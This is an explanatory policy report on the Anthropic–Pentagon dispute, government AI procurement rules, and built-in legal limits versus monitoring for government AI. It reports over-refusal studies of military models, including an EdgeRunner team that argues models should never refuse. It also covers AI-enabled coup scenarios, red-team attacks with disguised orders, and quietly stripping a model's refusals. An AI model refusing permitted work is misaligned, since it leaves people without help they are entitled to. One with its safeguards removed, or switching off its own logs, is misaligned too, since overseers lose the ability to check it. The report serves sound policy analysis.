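By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those bans were in place when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

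That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

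Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries, if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because the second treated as essential a product that the first treated as a danger to the military.

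Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to their military work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed his order to contractors.

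The formal designation followed on March 3 and relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the second statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on March 9. The day after the designation, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

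### What the courts decided

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. The injunction restored the situation before the orders but left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier by lawful means (Lin, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude."

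On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued, so that designation stayed in force while the other was blocked. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

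In her final judgment on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and the Fifth by giving the company no notice or chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit § 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read that as meaning covert acts, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. The Pentagon's four-page justification had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government offered no evidence for this and stopped relying on it. The judgment also covered final orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, MeriTalk reports.

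On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, while § 3252 refers to an adversary. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern, not a bad motive. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought § 4713 also required malicious intent.

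The majority also noted that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had found it undisputed that Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software and that the Pentagon tests each replacement before installing it. She had also found that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question.

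The majority's worry is still fair, because a model that can refuse may do so at a bad moment, and tests cannot rule this out. But it applies to every supplier. At a July hearing, government lawyers called AI models too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. Such opacity would be a reason for more testing and logging of whatever replaces Claude, and it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to field new models within 30 days of release.

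The two courts disagree about retaliation, since the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, but not about the Pentagon's freedom to buy from another supplier. Both cases concerned whether the government could penalize Anthropic for its position. Neither court decided whether the two bans were wise, whether the military may lawfully use AI in the ways the bans cover, or whether a company or the government should set such limits.

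### The dispute since September

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction had been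 on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and in September it was poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Michael still calls Anthropic a supply chain risk. In a CNBC interview on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the company's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions go well beyond the two bans in the court record. He may have meant the stricter commercial policy, which would matter for contractors who use the ordinary version of Claude, but he did not say so.

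### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February orders. On July 8 it said its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On its face, this list is longer than Anthropic's.

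The contract extracts that OpenAI published after signing let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit could shrink if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, whereas Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added firmer language on domestic surveillance.

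OpenAI also said it would run its models from the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. If this works as described, OpenAI could notice a breach that Anthropic could not. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. Outsiders cannot check either view without seeing the classified system.

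xAI reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified work in February. Google's Gemini is also replacing Claude on classified networks, and since Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, Google has presumably accepted a similar term. The Pentagon could therefore tolerate written limits, at least when they largely followed existing law. It would not accept limits that a company could maintain after the law or policy allowed the use.

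### Should governments, companies or legislatures decide?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A military also has to know before a battle that its tools will carry out every lawful order, and it cannot plan around dozens of suppliers with different rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI selling its product while keeping control over lawful uses.

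Part of the record supports him. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But the facts in Lin's judgment include no operation that either ban stopped, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

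A term that allows all lawful uses is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because it leaves decisions about what is allowed to officials who want to use the tool. The executive branch interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and there is little law on either disputed use. Agencies have bought commercial data about Americans' movements without a warrant. The requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons comes from a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

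The first argument for letting companies refuse is that businesses are ordinarily free not to sell. Developers also know from their own tests where a model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its limits on how its models behave and was not second-guessing military expertise. If AI takes over work from officials who might have refused an illegal order, a supplier's refusal could replace a little of the check those officials provided.

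This argument fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic could lift a weapons ban based on unreliability once Claude became reliable enough. A more accurate model would make mass surveillance more dangerous, so the surveillance ban depends mostly on a judgment about what a government should be able to do, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on that question. A company's principles can also change with its management or owners, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 19.

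The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, so one company's refusal denies the military a capability only if rivals refuse too or have much worse models. The bans still forced a public argument about uses that officials would otherwise have settled in private contracts. The size of the penalty affects whether another company will refuse. Anthropic feared losing 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the D.C. Circuit that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes leads to a designation. The group includes several prominent Democratic appointees, though its members served under both parties.

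A legislature could prevent disputes like this one by setting the limits in law. A statute would bind every supplier and every agency, and would still apply after a change of contractor or defense secretary. Legislators would also have to defend it in public. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and that companies should inform such decisions but not make them alone. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill that would restrict the use of AI for autonomous killing and domestic surveillance.

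Congress had good reason to act on this dispute but had not settled it nine months later. A ban would also need definitions clear enough to apply to real cases. For example, they would have to establish whether an agency that runs AI over location data for 10,000 people near a protest is conducting mass surveillance or an investigation. Someone outside the chain of command would also have to read the logs, because a statute, like a contract, needs someone to enforce it on a classified network.

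Legislation has the best claim of the three to decide which uses are acceptable, because it alone both binds the executive and is written by people who answer to voters. Until such legislation exists, there is a good case for letting a supplier openly decline a use before it signs a contract, and for letting the government go elsewhere without punishing the supplier. Anthropic had offered to leave, so the Pentagon could have taken that course in February.

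### The government's conditions for suppliers

The government sets conditions on its suppliers too. In April 2025, alongside the rules for high-impact systems, OMB issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It tells civilian agencies to avoid depending on one supplier, for example by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere. Suppliers may not use nonpublic government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts for high-impact AI must let the agency carry out the required safeguards, including testing and monitoring.

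The memo does not cover national security systems, but its advice about dependence on suppliers is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If an agency can change models in a week, one company's restrictions are a minor problem. Because the Pentagon needed more than six months, it had a reason to treat a disagreement over terms as a threat.

Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order that Trump titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It applies two principles to the language models that agencies buy:

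- Truth-seeking means answering factual questions accurately, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality means that the model does not manipulate answers in favor of an ideology. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

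Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, they must ask for the supplier's acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. The acceptable use policy is useful for more than neutrality, because an agency that reads it before signing knows which uses the supplier will refuse. If a supplier doesn't comply and has had a chance to fix the problem, the order lets the agency end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

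The General Services Administration (GSA) went further in a draft clause for civilian contracts in March 2026, a week after the Anthropic orders. The clause would have licensed the government to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose and barred the AI from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Such a clause would apply to refusals trained into the model as well as limits in the contract, so a supplier might have to retrain its model before selling it to the government. It could also discourage suppliers from building law-following AI if they were unsure whether a refusal on legal grounds counted as discretionary. The proposal GSA published for comment in June includes the notice periods and data rules described earlier, which would help an agency monitor a model regardless of who sets its limits.

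### How to test for neutrality

M-26-04 mostly calls for documents, and a supplier can describe its model as neutral without showing that it is. An agency could test neutrality itself with paired prompts. It would ask the model to write the best case for a tax cut and the best case against it, or to summarize the same complaint about a Republican and a Democratic senator. Reviewers with different politics, who don't know which model wrote the answers, would then compare the answers for quality, caveats and refusals.

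Suppose an agency runs 500 pairs of prompts. In most pairs, the model answers both versions or refuses both, which shows no difference in its refusals. It refuses only the left-leaning version in 30 pairs and only the right-leaning version in 12. If the model were equally likely to refuse either version, a split at least this uneven among the 42 pairs would occur less than 1% of the time. The agency should then read those 42 pairs, because some of the prompts may not have been equivalent.

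In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of this kind that used 1,350 pairs of prompts and had Claude as a grader. That is a helpful start, but an agency should not let a supplier's model grade its own answers. The agency should also test with its own instructions and typical files, since a model that is balanced in a debate may still summarize asylum claims differently depending on the applicant's politics.

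Truth-seeking needs a separate test, because a model that supports a true claim and a false one equally would meet a standard of symmetry while getting a fact wrong. Testers could ask questions with well-established answers, including some that are awkward for each party, and count the errors. They could also ask questions that experts have not settled and count confident answers as failures.

Whoever writes the answer key has a lot of power over the result. If political appointees write it, the test may measure whether a model agrees with the administration. Publishing the questions after each round would let outsiders check them, and replacing them would stop suppliers from training on the old ones. The order forbids developers from intentionally encoding a judgment, but no test of outputs can show intent. A lopsided result could come from the training data, so an agency should let the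 supplier explain and correct it before treating it as a breach.

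## Legal limits built into the tool, compared with monitoring after the fact

Anthropic chose the two bans it refused to drop. Law-following AI would instead take its limits from the law and refuse an illegal action even if its user ordered it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose such AI for future agents that could do any computer task as well as a human expert. They consider the case for it strongest where these agents take over work from government officials.

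### What a law-following system would do

Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Language models can read statutes and court rulings directly, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to make agents obey the law in general and look up the rules that apply. They care most about the core of constitutional law, criminal law and tort law (which covers compensation for injuries), and hardly at all about minor offenses such as jaywalking. They don't ask agents to obey every law, and they leave the exact list open.

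An agent also needs a way to decide doubtful cases. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach a conclusion that no court would accept and then act on it in thousands of cases. It could instead predict how a court would rule, leaving out improper ways to win, such as hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. But many legal questions about the executive branch never reach a court, so the agent would often have few rulings on which to base a prediction. It could ask a human lawyer, though doing so for every question would remove much of the speed that made it worth buying. The paper also allows for some legal risk, because people sometimes have to act without being sure what the law allows.

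Suppose a manager tells the hypothetical benefits agency's assistant to stop a claimant's payments without the hearing the law requires. A law-following assistant would refuse. If the manager told it to look for undeclared income, which is lawful, it would search the records the agency may use but would not break into the claimant's bank account. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define law-following AI to cover both illegal orders and illegal means. Their definition requires the assistant only to refuse an illegal order, not to report the manager, who could still ask a person to stop the payments.

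*Law-Following AI* calls the opposite of this design an "AI henchman," an agent that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would cause the user trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. An agent loyal to an office instead of a person would stop obeying a president when he left office, but until then it would still carry out his illegal orders.

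The paper illustrates the danger with a prison warden who wants to make an example of a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's daily medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the staff believed the note, and the state may be immune.

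O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them legal rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this their central innovation. They would also require agencies to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive role, for example by setting a minimum test score.

A reader of *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early online version of the idea, objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This objection is less convincing for a government tool, which may be following the preferences of an official who wants to break the law.

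### Obedient AI and coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most far-reaching argument for such limits in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI that obeyed one leader could replace the soldiers and civil servants who might otherwise refuse to take part in a coup. The leader would not have to replace a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

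A military AI system could be used in a coup even if nobody was planning one when the military bought it. In one scenario, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots will sometimes obey an illegal order. In another scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch with minimal legal checks, and goes ahead even after officials resign in protest.

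The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, and on governments giving it control of forces and offices that people now run. Davidson and his coauthors expect pressure to make military AI follow the law, so they don't claim that it will inevitably obey one leader. They also acknowledge that a leader who is seizing power could remove many of the safeguards. Partly for this reason, they want militaries to buy AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures would help even if the AI could not interpret the law.

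A narrower rule would forbid the tool only from helping to undermine the constitution, such as by helping someone use force to stop an elected successor from taking office. It would interfere with very little ordinary work and leave other abuses to courts and auditors, but it would not have protected the prisoner's eyesight. Even this narrow rule would sometimes require a quick decision on a disputed question. In South Korea's 2024 martial law crisis, commanders had hours to decide whether to obey, while the Constitutional Court took four months to remove the president from office.

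### Measured refusals on military questions

Existing models refuse some requests because of their general safety training, so these refusals are only a rough guide to how often a legal limit would obstruct lawful work.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% and gave evasive answers to another 12.8%, while GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%.

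Everyone who wrote the paper works for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, and they argue that such models should never refuse. The veterans were also told to write realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The results therefore show how models handle questions near the limit of what their safety training allows. A soldier who mostly asks about maintenance schedules would see far fewer refusals.

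*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues at Virginia Tech, 2026) found much lower refusal rates than EdgeRunner's test, using 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Even a model at the high end refused only about 1.7% of the questions. The researchers had screened the questions to avoid violence, and choosing between three written answers is less likely to set off a safety filter than helping to plan an ambush. DeepSeek R1 refused the least in EdgeRunner's test but was among the models that refused more often here, so an agency cannot assume that a model's refusal rate on one set of questions applies to its own work.

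The ARMOR test also measured how accurately models answer questions about the rules. The best models averaged about 95% and the weakest averaged 81%, with lower scores on questions about the treatment of detainees. Each question had a clear answer in a military document, so a model that gets one in 20 wrong will probably do worse on disputed questions. However, none of the models tested is among the strongest available now.

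Even rare refusals can do serious harm. Johns and colleagues note that the refusals tended to concern grave matters, such as when troops may use force. A unit under fire may not have time to rephrase its question, whereas a refusal that delays a benefits letter by an hour does little harm.

### Other costs of a built-in limit

An enemy could learn what a system refuses to do and exploit it. In their 2026 article on AI in the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how commanders could be confident that an adversary cannot exploit a built-in constraint. For example, if a targeting tool excluded every building marked with a red cross, an enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition depots. Human officers face the same trick, but they can check other evidence before deciding. A tool that referred such cases to an officer would be harder to exploit than one that excluded the buildings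 automatically.

A model that misreads a rule also affects every case in the agency, whereas an official who misreads it affects only his or her own cases. Participants in the law-following AI workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, raised the related problem that software may enforce rules more strictly than legislators intended. Many people who approve of speed limits, for example, would object to a fine for every breach. Participants also discussed whether a system should follow a law's wording or its purpose when the two conflict. A model that has learned that men commit more violent crime could even discriminate by refusing a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

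Whoever settles these questions gains power over every agency that uses the system. Inside the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually issues binding interpretations of the law on the president's behalf. In 2002 it approved brutal interrogation methods in memos that the government later withdrew. A system that followed the office's opinions would have helped with those interrogations, while rejecting them would have meant overruling the president's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require a system that rejects the office's opinions. They also worry that a single trial judge could change the behavior of every government AI agent at once, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

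Finally, officials whose requests keep failing may turn to tools that their agency has not approved. An official who uses a personal chatbot avoids both the limit and the log. If the task needs the agency's data, the official has to copy it out, which creates a new security problem. It is unclear how often limits drive officials to unapproved tools. An agency could measure this by introducing the limit in randomly chosen offices and comparing their traffic to public AI services with that of offices that don't have it yet.

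### One comparison with invented numbers

All the numbers in this comparison are invented. Officials make 100,000 requests, of which 50 are abusive. A built-in limit stops 90% of the abuses and wrongly refuses 2% of the 99,950 lawful requests. It leaves 5 abuses and causes 1,999 wrong refusals.

The alternative is to allow every request and monitor afterward. Knowing that someone may check deters 30% of the abuses, leaving 35. Reviewers detect 60% of those, or 21, and the agency can undo the harm in half of the detected cases, or 10.5 on average. That leaves harm equal to 24.5 abuses, and the tool wrongly refuses no requests.

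Let *L* be the harm that remains with the limit and *M* the harm that remains with monitoring, both counted in abuses, and let *W* be the number of wrong refusals. Ignoring the cost of review, the limit is better when one abuse does more harm than *W* / (*M* − *L*) wrong refusals. Here that is 1,999 / (24.5 − 5), or about 103.

If an official loses 15 minutes to each wrong refusal, 103 wrong refusals take up about 26 hours of work. Wrongly cutting off a family's income probably does more harm than that, so the limit would be better in that case, but looking up a neighbor's address out of curiosity may do less harm.

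The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Abuses left by the limit | Wrong refusals | Harm left by monitoring, in abuses | The limit is better if one abuse costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1,999 | 24.5 | 103 wrong refusals |
| The limit wrongly refuses 0.2% | 5 | 200 | 24.5 | 10 |
| The limit wrongly refuses 10% | 5 | 9,995 | 24.5 | 513 |
| The agency cannot undo any harm | 5 | 1,999 | 35 | 67 |
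| The agency can undo all detected harm | 5 | 1,999 | 14 | 222 |
| There are 500 abuses | 50 | 1,990 | 245 | 10 |
| The limit stops 60% of abuses | 20 | 1,999 | 24.5 | 444 |
| The limit stops 50% of abuses | 25 | 1,999 | 24.5 | Monitoring is always better |
| Nobody reads the logs, and officials know it | 5 | 1,999 | 50 | 44 |

The rate of wrong refusals matters a great deal because lawful requests outnumber abuses by about 2,000 to one. Cutting that rate from 2% to 0.2% lowers the threshold tenfold. Stopping all 50 abuses instead of 45 would lower it only from 103 to about 82.

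The result can reverse if people switch to unapproved tools. If 20 of the 45 people the limit stops commit the same abuse with another tool, 25 abuses remain, and monitoring is better no matter how harmful each abuse is. Monitoring may also prevent less abuse than it seems to, because some of the 15 people it appears to deter may have switched tools too.

Including the work of review in the comparison would favor the built-in limit, since reviewers must read many innocent requests for each abuse they find. But the limit also takes work to build and test.

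### When each approach works better

Built-in limits work best when the harm is irreversible and the law is clear. Suppose the agency cannot undo any harm, and the limit wrongly refuses only 0.2% of lawful requests because it applies a rule that few people dispute. The limit is then better than monitoring after the fact if one abuse does more harm than about seven wrong refusals. A rule against deporting someone while a court order forbids it would fit these conditions, provided the system has an up-to-date record of court orders.

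A coup is the extreme case of irreversible harm, because a leader who succeeds can dismiss the auditors and judges who would have acted on the logs.

Monitoring works better when the harm is reversible and people disagree about the law. Suppose the agency can undo all the harm it detects, but the limit often misapplies the law, so it stops only 60% of abuses and wrongly refuses 10% of lawful requests. Harm then remains from 20 abuses under the limit and 14 under monitoring, and the limit also causes 9,995 wrong refusals. Disputes about which expenses a benefits claimant may deduct would fit this case, if the agency can find and repay the people it underpaid.

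Built-in limits and later monitoring both work poorly when the harm is irreversible and the law is disputed, as in a strike on a building that may serve both soldiers and civilians. Soldiers may die if the tool refuses to help, and monitoring would catch a mistake only after the strike had killed people in the building. A person with time to examine the evidence should make such decisions, and the tool can help by pausing and showing what is in doubt.

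### Refusal with a recorded override

An agency can let officials override a refusal if they give their name and a reason. In the invented example, suppose officials override 95% of the wrong refusals, leaving 100 in place. Of the 45 people whose abuses the limit would have stopped, 30 give up and 15 override it. Reviewers read every override, identify all 15 abuses and undo half of the harm from them. The remaining harm equals that of 12.5 abuses, 7.5 from the overrides and 5 that the limit missed.

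On these assumptions, the override is the best of the three options if one abuse does as much harm as about 8 to 253 wrong refusals. Monitoring alone is better below that range, and an absolute limit is better above it. These figures ignore the time officials spend explaining themselves.

Building legal limits into the tool also makes review easier. About one override in 128 is abusive, compared with about one request in 2,000. At five minutes each, reading all 1,914 overrides would take 160 hours, while reading every request would take more than 8,000.

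Officials who meet 44 wrong refusals for every correct one, as in this example, may start overriding out of habit, without reading the warning. An agency could test this by giving officials fictional cases in which some refusals are right and others wrong, then counting how often they override each kind. It could also require a written reason for overrides in some offices, chosen at random, and only a button press in others, to see whether requiring a reason prevents more abuses or only wastes time.

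### Approval by two people

For more serious actions, the agency can require a second official to approve an override before the tool acts. If the second official rejects 80% of the 15 abusive overrides, only 3 go ahead. Checking overrides beforehand takes about as long as reviewing them afterward, but every lawful request has to wait. A tool used at night or under fire would need an approver on duty.

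The 80% figure assumes the second official judges independently. A subordinate may approve whatever the boss wants, and two officials who report to the same minister may both follow an illegal order from the minister. For decisions that affect rights, the approver should work outside the requester's chain of command, and software should assign approvers so the requester cannot choose a friend.

An agency can test whether approvers judge requests independently by sending them fictional requests with serious defects. Half of the approvers would be shown that a senior colleague had already approved the request, and the other half would not. If the first group caught 50% of the defects and the second group caught 80%, the agency should hide earlier approvals from approvers. It should also record how long lawful requests wait and how often officials avoid the process by splitting one action into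 several smaller ones.

### Narrow absolute limits with broad logging

An agency can also set absolute limits on a few actions and log everything else. Suppose 5 of the 50 abuses are grave, and a narrow limit stops 90% of these while wrongly refusing one lawful request in 10,000, or about 10 requests in total. On average, the limit would leave harm equal to half a grave abuse, compared with 2.45 grave abuses under monitoring alone. The limit is worth having if one grave abuse does more harm than about five wrong refusals.

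The list of actions the tool must refuse should include helping with a coup and switching off the log, since reviewers depend on the log for everything else. Legislators should write the list in public, because a secret list would give whoever wrote it power that nobody could check. They should keep it short, since each added rule brings new disputes and mistaken refusals.

To measure wrong refusals, the agency can run the limit on real requests and record what it would refuse, without blocking anything. Lawyers would then review those requests mixed with ones the limit would have allowed, without knowing which were which. If the true rate of wrong refusals is one in 10,000, a trial of 30,000 requests would produce only about three, so the agency needs a long trial before it can trust the figure. Real requests contain too few serious abuses to show how many the limit stops. To measure that,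 a red team has to attack a copy of the system with disguised orders, false claims of legal authority and illegal tasks divided into innocent-looking steps.

Someone also has to check that the limit is still there. FitzGerald and colleagues altered a version of their company's model to suppress its refusals, and the share of the veterans' questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. Its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%, so officials using such a model might not notice the change. An agency that holds a copy of a law-following model might be able to remove its legal limits in a similar way. An outside inspector could check for this by regularly comparing the installed model with the approved version and giving it a few orders it should refuse.
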